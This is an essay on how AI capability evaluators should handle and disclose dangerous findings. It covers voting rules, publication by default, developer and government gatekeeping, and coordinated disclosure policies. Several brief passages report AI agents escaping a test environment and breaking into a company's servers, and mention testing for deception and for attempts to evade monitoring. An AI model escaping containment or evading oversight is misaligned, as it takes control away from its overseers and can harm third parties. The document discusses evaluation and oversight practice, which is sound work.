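Most groups already understand majority voting, and the arithmetic is strongly in its favour. When V* is −1, each evaluator wrongly favours publication with a probability of 0.159. For a vote among five to go wrong, at least three must make that mistake together. There are ten ways to choose which three are wrong, five ways to choose which four are, and one way for all five to be wrong, so the probability is

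10 × 0.159³ × 0.841² + 5 × 0.159⁴ × 0.841 + 0.159⁵ ≈ 0.03

In the example, A loses by four votes to one and keeps the prompts private, however strongly it feels.

The table compares the rules for five evaluators. The last column gives each rule's average net benefit as a share of what an evaluator that always knew the true value would achieve.

| Rule | Harmful finding (V* = −1) published | Beneficial finding (V* = +1) withheld | Share of the best possible result |
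|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 58% | 0.01% | 53% |
| One fixed member decides | 16% | 16% | 71% |
| Each uses a bar of 1.13 | 8% | 5% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 88% |
| All average their estimates | 1% | 1% | 91% |

Voting comes close to full pooling and requires the evaluators to exchange only a yes or a no. But they still have to know what they are voting on and who else is voting.

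If a real vote is too risky or too slow, A can imagine one and publish only if it thinks most of those who could publish would be in favour. A does not have to tell anyone about the prompts or know exactly who else has them. It does have to predict the others' opinions, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. If A assumes that the others also expect a quick fix from the developer, it will imagine a majority in favour and publish. Bostrom and colleagues reply that imagining a vote should still help somewhat, provided the most optimistic agents realise they are unusually optimistic.

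### Who should have a vote

The simplest electorate consists of everyone able to publish. Bostrom and colleagues raise several doubts about it and leave them open.

Publication affects many people who don't hold the finding. If two of three evaluators favoured releasing the prompts but almost everyone the prompts put at risk would object, a vote among the three would seem a poor guide to what is right. One could extend the vote to everyone affected, or to everyone competent to judge.

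Limiting the vote to those who hold the finding may also skew it, because the evaluators who looked for the prompts are likely to be the ones who worried less about the danger. An AI evaluator that declined to test for help with pathogens because it thought the work too dangerous, for example, would have no say over what to do with the results of such tests.

Outsiders can't easily judge a secret, however, and telling them the secret would disclose it before they voted. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a way round this when the vote is imagined. A can picture outsiders who understand the prompts and ask whether they would want the prompts released in the actual world, where few people know about them.

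There is also a case for excluding evaluators from a vote on disclosure if they would publish regardless of the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries deciding whether to cool the planet. Four will accept the result of a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the others decide. It seems unfair for the fifth country to influence the others without making the same sacrifice, and excluding it might encourage countries to accept such votes.

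Suppose that one of five evaluators, E, publishes whenever its own estimate is above zero, regardless of the vote. Excluding E from the vote doesn't change the chance of publication, so the decision to exclude it is only about fairness and incentives. If E favours publication, the finding comes out anyway. If E is opposed, publication needs three of the other four votes, whether or not E's vote is counted. For a finding with V* = −1, the chance of publication is about 17% with or without E's vote. One defector thus undoes much of the benefit of voting, though 17% is still far better than the 58% chance without voting.

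Conformity could also strengthen groups that are already too powerful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of mafia bosses who can each break up a cartel by leaving it. Society may be better off if they don't learn to defer to one another. Evaluators that all depend on developers for access might likewise vote to withhold a finding that would embarrass a developer, and describe the decision as caution. Whistleblowers are the clearest case, since their colleagues would usually outvote them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a vote among a wider group, real or imagined, may give a better answer. Consulting a wider group is harder, though, when the finding is secret.

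### Whether people can reason this way

Private adjustment demands the most of an evaluator's reasoning, and Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that people can usually do it. People only roughly resemble ideal reasoners, and they seldom have a numerical value for an action that they can compare with a threshold of 1.13.

Experiments mostly support this doubt. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports the results of a 1994 study by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, in which people bid for an item that the seller could refuse to sell. In one version, bidders should have realised that a seller who accepted probably had an item of low value. The best bid allowing for this was about 3.00, but the average bid was 3.78. In another version, overlooking this made no difference to the best bid, which was 2.00, and the average bid was 2.03. The bidders came close to the best amount except when it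 depended on what the seller's acceptance implied.

People have similar trouble with votes. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) describes an experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa in which committee members largely failed to consider that their votes mattered only when decisive. They did much better when they saw the others' votes first. This is a reason to ask the other evaluators, where that is safe, rather than guess what their silence means.

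*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments that tested the curse with 1,518 people, including AI researchers, elected policymakers, doctors and judges. Participants often took an action for the whole group when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more cautious, but they usually still acted too often. Their caution reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

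In one of the games, a prize was hidden in one of two boxes. The group opened the first box unless any member insisted on the second, and each member had a private hint of known reliability. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava simulated the game on a computer, using formulas fitted to the study's data. When the prize is one cent, simulated players insist on the second box once they are about 76% confident that it holds the prize in a group of three, and about 77% confident in a group of fifty. The best threshold rises from about 75% to 97%. Because people barely changed their threshold as the group grew, those in small groups were close to the best policy as much by luck as by judgement.

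Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a study of mock juries in which individuals did take into account that their vote matters only when it is decisive, and another that found firms bidding very rationally in US federal auctions. Those firms had money at stake and many auctions to learn from. An evaluator deciding for the first time whether to publish a dangerous finding has no such practice, so a fixed rule adopted beforehand is probably safer than a calculation made at the time.

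### Armstrong's reply: institutions usually absorb the curse

Armstrong accepts the argument but doubts that it matters in most of life. Societies have dealt with many rash or over-optimistic people and built institutions that limit the damage. A single city could perhaps afford to start cooling the planet, but Armstrong finds it hard to believe that one would go ahead against everyone else's wishes. Countries would negotiate, and in the process share information and compare their estimates.

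Some institutions depend on people who trust their own judgement too much. Most new businesses fail, so the curse is a fair warning to each entrepreneur. That is no reason for fewer people to try, because bad ideas fail in the market and everyone benefits from the good ones. Courts, politics and universities also make use of partial and biased views by setting them against each other.

On this view, individual restraint matters most where such protection is missing. Armstrong names three kinds of case:

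- **Small chances of extreme disaster.** The usual safety reviews were designed for ordinary research problems and may not cope with these.
- **Thinly regulated fields.** In the 1920s governments were not equipped to control pollution, so the designer of leaded petrol had nobody to catch the mistake and should have taken much more care.
- **New technologies.** Rules seldom exist before a technology does. The danger is greater when a large company can reach so many people at once that regulators will struggle to reverse the change.

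In 2016, Armstrong placed future AI, but not the AI of the time, in all three groups. He concluded that people in such fields shouldn't rely on their first, naive judgement, but he did not say they should never act alone.

The same test can distinguish between capability findings. An evaluator can publish a headline score on its own judgement at little risk, because if the score is too high, others can repeat the test and correct it, much as later trials can expose a bad drug. A's prompts are riskier to publish because they work on a model that nobody can recall, no regulator screens them before they reach readers, and the worst outcome is rare and severe. For a finding like that, the evaluator's own restraint may be the only safeguard.

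## The case for publishing by default

Rules of deference help only if evaluators would otherwise publish too much. People who favour publication by default think evaluators are more likely to publish too little. They want an evaluator to release a finding unless whoever wants to withhold it can name a specific harm that the release would do.

### The historical record

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own principle. They write that it is "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if everyone in the past had conformed. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents and visionaries who faced hostile contemporaries and institutions that tried to stop them.

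Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study that revealed how hopeless the military situation in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with clearance to read the study presumably thought leaking it would not serve the common good. If Ellsberg had followed the principle of conformity and imagined a vote among them, he would have kept the papers secret.

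*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds more names, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of incoming missiles to be false. The post argues that acting alone does far more good than harm in most fields, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress in all of them. It makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where people already understand the dangers. In other fields, it argues that those who favour inaction should offer "arguments about specific harms".

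Bostrom and colleagues reply first that the record may be misleading, because people may remember the successes better, perhaps because these were rarer than the failures but more extreme. That explanation weakens their reply, since rare, extreme successes can outweigh common failures. If nine unilateral acts each do 1 unit of harm and a tenth does 20 units of good, the world still gains 11 units. A better reason to distrust the record is that dangerous-capability findings may follow the opposite pattern, in which most publications do a little good but a rare one helps someone kill many people.

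The heroes in these stories also differ from the agents in the model. One commenter on the post points out that most of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so they were poor judges of the common good. Tubman and Schindler saved people whose lives meant nothing to those they defied. Semmelweis made a claim that other doctors could test and drop if it was wrong. Petrov is famous for holding back an alarm, so his case supports independent judgement more than disclosure.

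These cases support publishing a finding when insiders have a motive to hide it or others can correct it. An embarrassing safety score meets both conditions, but a set of prompts that gets dangerous help from an open-weight model may meet neither.

The wider vote that Bostrom and colleagues suggest for whistleblowers might have favoured Ellsberg, because many outsiders may have wanted him to release the papers. The public would probably also want to know if a widely used AI model failed a safety test, so a wider vote would often favour publishing a poor score.

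Bostrom and colleagues' most important reply is that other pressures once discouraged unilateral action. The curse makes people act alone too often, but obedience and fear of punishment make them do it too rarely. If those pressures were stronger, the curse may have brought the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level, and conformity would have made things worse even though the curse was real. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this has changed in science, which now rewards originality and being first, so they think the curse may be more dangerous there than ever. The LessWrong post disputes this, arguing that dissenters still risk lawsuits, lost funding and missed promotions, and that people still conform by habit and out of loyalty.

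In the worked example of five evaluators, the best shared bar for publication was 1.13, which achieved 83% of the best possible result. Suppose outside pressure already has the same effect as a bar of 1.13, and the evaluators add another 1.13 to counter the curse. The chance that someone publishes a finding with V* = −1 falls from 8% to 0.3%, but the chance that a finding with V* = +1 stays private rises from 5% to 58%. The group now achieves only 54% of the best possible result, almost the same as the 53% it achieves with no restraint.

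### Pressure on evaluators to stay silent

Much of the documented pressure comes from developers' access terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) asked AI companies how outside evaluators could publish their findings. The possible answers ranged from evaluators publishing freely after a model's release to the company publishing the report itself after review and possible redaction.

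METR has worked under several such arrangements. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence, and each company could approve which of that evidence METR shared. In October 2026, METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, which had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

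METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, on better terms. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, saying that the company had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

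Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information about its safety work: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Only the first reason concerns public safety, so a developer that can redact for both may hold back findings that would be harmless to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements for outside evaluators are also restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models or safeguards from inside the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but this pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

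Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one of the four. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't learn from its report if one of them is more dangerous than any model on sale.

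The agreement also protects Transluce's independence. Transluce takes no payment beyond the cost of computing, controls what its report says and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's own four-month pilot. These disclosures at least let readers know that something is missing, though they may not know what.

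People who work for a developer can face more direct pressure. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, which was investigating an incident at OpenAI at the company's invitation. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers fear that the dismissals have made their former colleagues less willing to speak freely. Even if OpenAI is right that the three broke its rules, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a reason to say less.

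None of this proves that a developer has suppressed an important finding. Anthropic had a veto in October and didn't use it. But an evaluator that wants access to the next model may soften a report before the developer reads it, and outsiders can't see when that happens. Government institutes may feel similar pressure from the ministers or officials who set their budgets, especially if a finding would embarrass a company the government wants to attract. All the cases above involve developers, so the argument about government funding is based only on incentives.

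Evaluators also face unequal pressure not to publish, and the least restrained can publish even if the others hold back. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has signed no agreement and has no access to lose. Suppose that four of five evaluators face pressure equal to a bar of 1.13 and the fifth faces none. The chance that someone publishes a finding with V* = −1 is then 21%, compared with 58% if none of the five faces pressure and 8% if all of them do. The argument from existing pressure is therefore strongest for unreleased models, which only a developer's staff and chosen partners can test, and weakest for open-weight models, where a mistaken publication is also hardest to repair.

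### Why safety standards need public evidence

Secrecy does further harm when nobody yet knows how to judge a danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra makes this argument about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August.

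Cotra believes that keeping the risk acceptably low will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and between countries. People can't write such standards until they agree on how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well those measures work, and they don't yet agree. Companies publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. Most of the companies' claims are also too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute.

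Cotra therefore thinks producing evidence is more urgent than verifying what companies say. Evaluators should investigate as scientists do and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means.

Publishing by default could help companies learn from each other. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange details in private, and Cotra says attempts to set up such exchanges have struggled. Researchers at AI companies already read their rivals' public reports for ideas, but the reports seldom contain enough detail to copy a safety method and see whether it works elsewhere.

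Publication also involves scientists who don't work for AI companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company employees from moving fast, so they might weigh speed against safety differently. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator announces only its verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it did careful work, and a developer can more easily get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

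This last point partly answers the unilateralist's curse. Pooling evidence was the most accurate remedy for five evaluators, but it required them to find one another and agree to share. Publishing evidence lets evaluators who have never heard of each other correct one another's mistakes about how dangerous a model is, although it can't undo a mistaken decision to publish.

The argument is weaker for some of the capabilities that evaluators test. Evidence that a model tries to escape monitoring would do little to help someone make a pathogen, but evidence from a test of laboratory skills may include the corrected laboratory procedure. A report detailed enough for a rival to copy a safety method may also let it copy an elicitation method, which could make the rival's own model more dangerous.

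Cotra accepts that evaluators have too little time to publish everything and that companies will insist on redactions to protect their intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still says that a careful reader's interpretation of the report should be about as good as her own. If she is right, the public can get much of the benefit of open evidence without the details most useful for misuse.

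People writing a standard on AI help with dangerous laboratory work could similarly use the number of attempts, the skill of the testers and the margin of error without seeing any successful prompts. Companies might or might not change their conduct in response to the standard.

### Publishing scores and keeping the tests private

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is a working example of publication by default. Gray Swan promises to publish every result, but not the test items. The tracker's 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks cover nine areas of risk. Gray Swan classes four of these as catastrophic: chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The other five include security and bias.

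The company collects many of its attacks through public competitions, which it calls the Arena. It has held 19 since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. In the latest, in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, about 2.8% of which got past a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The public can learn from these figures how often attacks work, and against which models, without seeing the wording of any attack.

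This kind of rule changes how the curse operates. If Gray Swan publishes every score, nobody there decides whether a particular score is safe to release, so one person's optimism about that score can't cause its release. The decision is instead whether to adopt the rule, which is good only if the findings it covers do more good than harm on average.

Suppose, as before, that the values of findings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If their average value is 0, the harm from publishing everything cancels the good. If the average is +1, publishing everything achieves 92% of the best possible result, even though about one finding in six does harm. Safety scores plausibly have a high average value, but working attack prompts for models that nobody can withdraw probably don't.

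Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the companies it rates. Its *Latest News* says that Anthropic and OpenAI use its security platform and that it has raised $40 million from investors. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers pre-release tests, with findings they can cite in their own reports. A public promise to publish everything gives Gray Swan a reason not to drop a customer's bad result. Outsiders can't fully check that promise, because only Gray Swan knows which tests it has run. The test items are private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly. They can report errors, though, and the company keeps a public log of changes.

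SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI models, makes similar concessions. It gives overall statistics instead of results for each task, so that developers can't train their models to do well on particular tasks. Where it thinks disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's, so that others don't take its findings out of context. It may also refuse to run a test if the protections against misuse are too weak.

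METR, Gray Swan and SecureBio all withhold something that another evaluator would need to repeat their work exactly. The most defensible version of publication by default therefore covers scores, margins of error and a general account of the method, but not private test items, successful attack prompts or dangerous outputs. Anyone who wanted to publish those too would have to explain why the exception for weapons technology, which even the LessWrong post accepts, doesn't apply.

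### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Even a default with exceptions requires someone to decide when an exception applies. Suppose that publishing a finding would do a specific harm, and that each evaluator who holds it has a 90% chance of noticing the harm and publishes otherwise. With five evaluators, the chance that at least one overlooks the harm and publishes is 41%. With thirty, it is 96%. Requiring evaluators to identify a specific harm before withholding a finding does not remove the curse if each evaluator decides alone, because any evaluator that misses the harm will publish.

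Some harms are also hard to specify in advance. Thomas Austin expected little harm from a few rabbits, and a demand for specific objections would probably not have stopped him. A new elicitation method might look harmless on today's models and become dangerous on a later one.

An evaluator can correct a wrong score, and SecureBio publishes corrections when it finds errors or changes its mind, but no evaluator can take back published prompts that work on models people have already downloaded. If publishing is the default, the first evaluator to release a hazardous finding by mistake therefore makes it permanently public, whatever the other evaluators decide.

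Those who favour publication can answer that withholding a finding also does permanent damage, since a late warning can't help people an unsafe model has already harmed. This is a good reason to publish quickly when a score or a short description is enough to warn people, but a much weaker reason to publish the full method at the same time.

A short waiting period could reduce the risk while keeping publication as the default. The evaluator would tell the others what it planned to release and go ahead unless they named a specific harm. The rule could require two objections to stop a release, since requiring only one would bring back the veto problem. In the example with five evaluators, suppose one has overlooked the harm and the other four each have an independent 90% chance of noticing it. The chance that fewer than two of them would notice it is about 1 in 270. However, the others would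 have to see enough of the finding to judge it, so the evaluator would first have to decide whom to trust with it.

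## The case for controlled sharing: a single gatekeeper or a trusted circle

An evaluator that wants a second opinion before publishing must choose whom to trust with the finding. Supporters of controlled sharing would not leave that choice, or the decision to publish, to the individual evaluator. The finding would go to a limited set of recipients, some of whom would see more detail than others, before or instead of publication. Under the strictest arrangement, a single gatekeeper, usually the model's developer or the developer's home government, decides what anyone else may learn. Under a looser one, the finding goes first to a trusted circle of organisations that can act on it, following rules they agreed beforehand.

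### When one body decides

A single gatekeeper removes the curse because the chance of a harmful publication grows with the number of evaluators that can each publish, and a gatekeeper reduces that number to one. Even if thirty evaluators test a model under contract and several want to publish a finding, it comes out only if the gatekeeper agrees. A finding with V* = −1 would be published 16% of the time under a gatekeeper, compared with over 99% of the time if all thirty could publish freely.

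Letting a developer or government decide has the same arithmetic as letting the tallest agent decide, but developers and governments are better qualified. A developer usually knows its model best and can often fix a weakness once it learns of one. A government can ask its intelligence agencies who might misuse a finding. Both can enforce their decisions, the developer by contract and the government by law.

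A developer that controls what becomes public may be willing to show evaluators more. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would show evaluators the information and let them publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Without a right to redact, it would probably have kept much of that information from METR.

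However, nobody corrects a single gatekeeper's errors. The gatekeeper wrongly withholds 16% of findings with V* = +1, whereas five evaluators who could each publish independently would almost never all withhold the same one. Withholding a finding may also hide the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

A gatekeeper may also have interests of its own. Developers have rivals, customers and investors. Suppose these lead a developer to publish only if its estimate is above 1 instead of above 0. It then releases 2% of findings with V* = −1 but withholds half of those with V* = +1. It achieves 55% of the best possible result, down from 71% for an impartial gatekeeper and barely above the 53% achieved by five evaluators who can each publish. Thirty such evaluators achieve only 17%, less than the 26% a developer would achieve even if it published only when its estimate was above 2.

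How much a gatekeeper controls depends on the contract. The developers whose evidence METR used in its first Frontier Risk Report had no editorial control over the text. Anthropic had more say over METR's short pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic also supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. METR disclosed all this alongside the summary, so readers can at least allow for the developer's influence.

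### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

A gatekeeper can leave an evaluator's conclusions intact but remove the reasons for them. This happened in November 2026 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August and October METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and interviews with researchers.

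Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it was only 1.3 times as fast or as much as 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

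METR could disclose whether redactions affected its findings, as in its review of Anthropic's risk report. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The remaining evidence is much weaker than the conclusion. According to Brinsa, METR's main public analysis uses a composite of many benchmark scores, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. That figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and METR found that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only the public evidence therefore can't rule out that progress has hardly sped up. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

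Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. That conclusion matters a lot for forecasts, but outsiders can't examine the reasoning behind it.

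Anthropic's explanation has merit. If the evidence showed other developers how to speed up their research, publishing it could worsen the danger METR was investigating. A gatekeeper that cared only about the common good might have removed the same passages. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which passages it would have removed if it had none.

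An earlier risk report shows why it helps to give an outsider access to private findings. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR could read, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could know how close the estimate was to 2.

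A British parliamentary committee then asked to see the whole assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a committee that would hold it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz backs a similar suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

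A single gatekeeper tends to decide together whether the public should have the evidence and whether anyone else should. Byrne's request separates these questions. Giving the committee a copy would add recipients who could leak the evidence, but it would also let people who don't work for Anthropic and weren't chosen by it judge whether METR's conclusions follow from that evidence.

### A government that keeps its rules secret

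Making the home government the gatekeeper avoids some of these problems, since a government isn't competing to sell AI models. But a government can be just as hard to check. By early August 2026 the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

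The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reported in September that the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to produce key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit. In *White House withholds AI testing framework records*, Reed (2026) reported that the administration withheld 30 documents, citing national security among other reasons.

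Anthropic withheld evidence about its own research, while the White House is withholding the rules for testing everyone's models. Some of those rules should stay secret for good reasons. A developer that knows the exact tests can train a model to pass them, and a list of what the government looks for could show a hostile state what it might overlook. These reasons don't obviously apply to the procedure for handling findings. An evaluator willing to let the government decide needs to know where to send a finding, who will read it, how long a decision takes and how to dispute it.

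Secrecy can also favour some companies over others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large companies had read the framework, while developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. A coalition from the left and the right wanted the government to publish it. Companies that have read the rules can prepare for them, and those with the most to gain from an early look already dominate the market.

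### Why the gate disappears once the weights are public

A developer has nearly complete control over findings about a model before releasing it, less once customers can buy access to it, and none once anyone can download the weights.

Suppose that a gatekeeper decides for ten evaluators under contract, and that five others have downloaded the model and made the same discovery. Six parties then decide independently whether to publish, and the chance that at least one of them publishes a finding with V* = −1 is 65%. If the gatekeeper never publishes anything, the chance falls only to 58%.

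A gatekeeper's control may not last for closed models either, because elicitation methods may carry over to other models and open-weight models may catch up. Secrecy about a closed model therefore mainly delays the spread of the capability. The value of that delay depends on whether anyone uses it to prepare, and nobody can if the gatekeeper tells no one.

### Telling the defenders first

Such a delay is established practice in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, and the maker writes a patch before the finder publishes the details. A deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the report, and a coordinator may pass messages between the two or alert other companies whose programs have the same flaw.

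In June 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adapted this process to AI. A "finder", such as a developer or an outside evaluator, would report a dangerous capability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would examine the evidence and send noteworthy reports to "defenders", who would get as much time as possible to respond before the public heard about the capability. Government agencies could fix weaknesses in society's defences, AI companies could limit what their models do, and companies that rent out computing power could add security and keep records.

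The proposal includes two imagined cases. In one, a developer discovers before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and the government works with AI companies to use the same ability to defend critical infrastructure. In the other, improvements to an openly available biological design tool make it noticeably better at designing pathogens. Since nobody can recall the tool, governments track its progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

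Experts interviewed for the proposal widely agreed that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies afraid of being punished for silence might report everything and swamp the coordinator. Others might say nothing, fearing that the law wouldn't protect a report that fell outside the definition.

The proposal recommended strengthening the reports that an October 2023 executive order required developers to give the government, but it soon lost that part of its legal basis when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The framework of August 2026 is voluntary, and because it remains secret, outsiders can't tell whether it provides for a coordinator. Parts of the idea have since appeared in guidance for government institutes and in the policies of individual evaluators.

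### Sorting findings by what they contain

The British and American institutes have better access to leading developers than their foreign counterparts. Thurnherr wrote for them about what they should share with the body now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links government institutes that test AI. Sharing would help the institutes avoid duplicating work. It could also help them agree on standards, so that developers would face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules.

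Thurnherr asks whether each piece of information could include a company's proprietary information, and whether leaking it could advance research into more capable models or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it by default. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

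Thurnherr calls the information that is safe to share "No Brainers". It includes standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, software for running tests, and lessons about running an institute. The "Gray Area" contains early research, forecasts of model capabilities, detailed evaluation methods, and test results for models already on the market. "High Trust" information includes companies' reports of cyberattacks against them, access to unreleased models, and pre-release test results if the institute would share them before the release.

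The same result can therefore move from "High Trust" to the "Gray Area" on the day the model goes on sale. Thurnherr reasons that early results are valuable to a developer's competitors and to rival states, and that a developer who feels betrayed may stop cooperating with its own country's institute. But a warning is most useful to other governments before release, when they still have time to prepare. Under these tiers, a developer outside the circle keeps much of a gatekeeper's power because the institutes depend on its goodwill. Thurnherr expects this goodwill to matter less if governments gain stronger powers to demand information, and accepts that the framework would then need to change.

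### Sorting recipients by what they can do

ISED's 2026 Canadian guidance recommends as much transparency as possible by default, then distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and the developers or owners of the system.

The public should learn what a test was for, how it worked, which model version and settings the evaluator used, how uncertain the results are, and whether the evaluator has a conflict of interest. Trusted actors may receive more sensitive details under suitable controls. Developers may need everything, including the exact weaknesses, because they have to fix them.

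ISED would keep three kinds of material from the public, including test questions and answers about building weapons or attacking computers. An evaluator can instead explain how it built and checked the test, and perhaps add invented examples. Details of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards, should go only to those with an established role in making models safer, such as the developer or an institute in the Network.

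The remaining category is test sets that developers might train on, which would make later scores meaningless. An evaluator might withhold even harmless questions to keep the test accurate. ISED recommends withholding a large share of the questions, because a developer could use even a published sample to generate similar ones for training.

### An evaluator's own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for the work of independent evaluators. Requirement 5.4 obliges them to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, is one example.

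Transluce separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be clearly undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help in causing harm soon, and have a specific, feasible fix. The category covers ordinary software flaws and a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as severe ones that concern cyberattacks or biology, and "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request.

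Transluce will generally report a security vulnerability to the developer first and won't normally delay publication for more than 60 days after the report. It can extend the period if the developer agrees and is making an honest effort to fix the vulnerability. If other systems may be affected, Transluce may also warn the companies that develop or host them.

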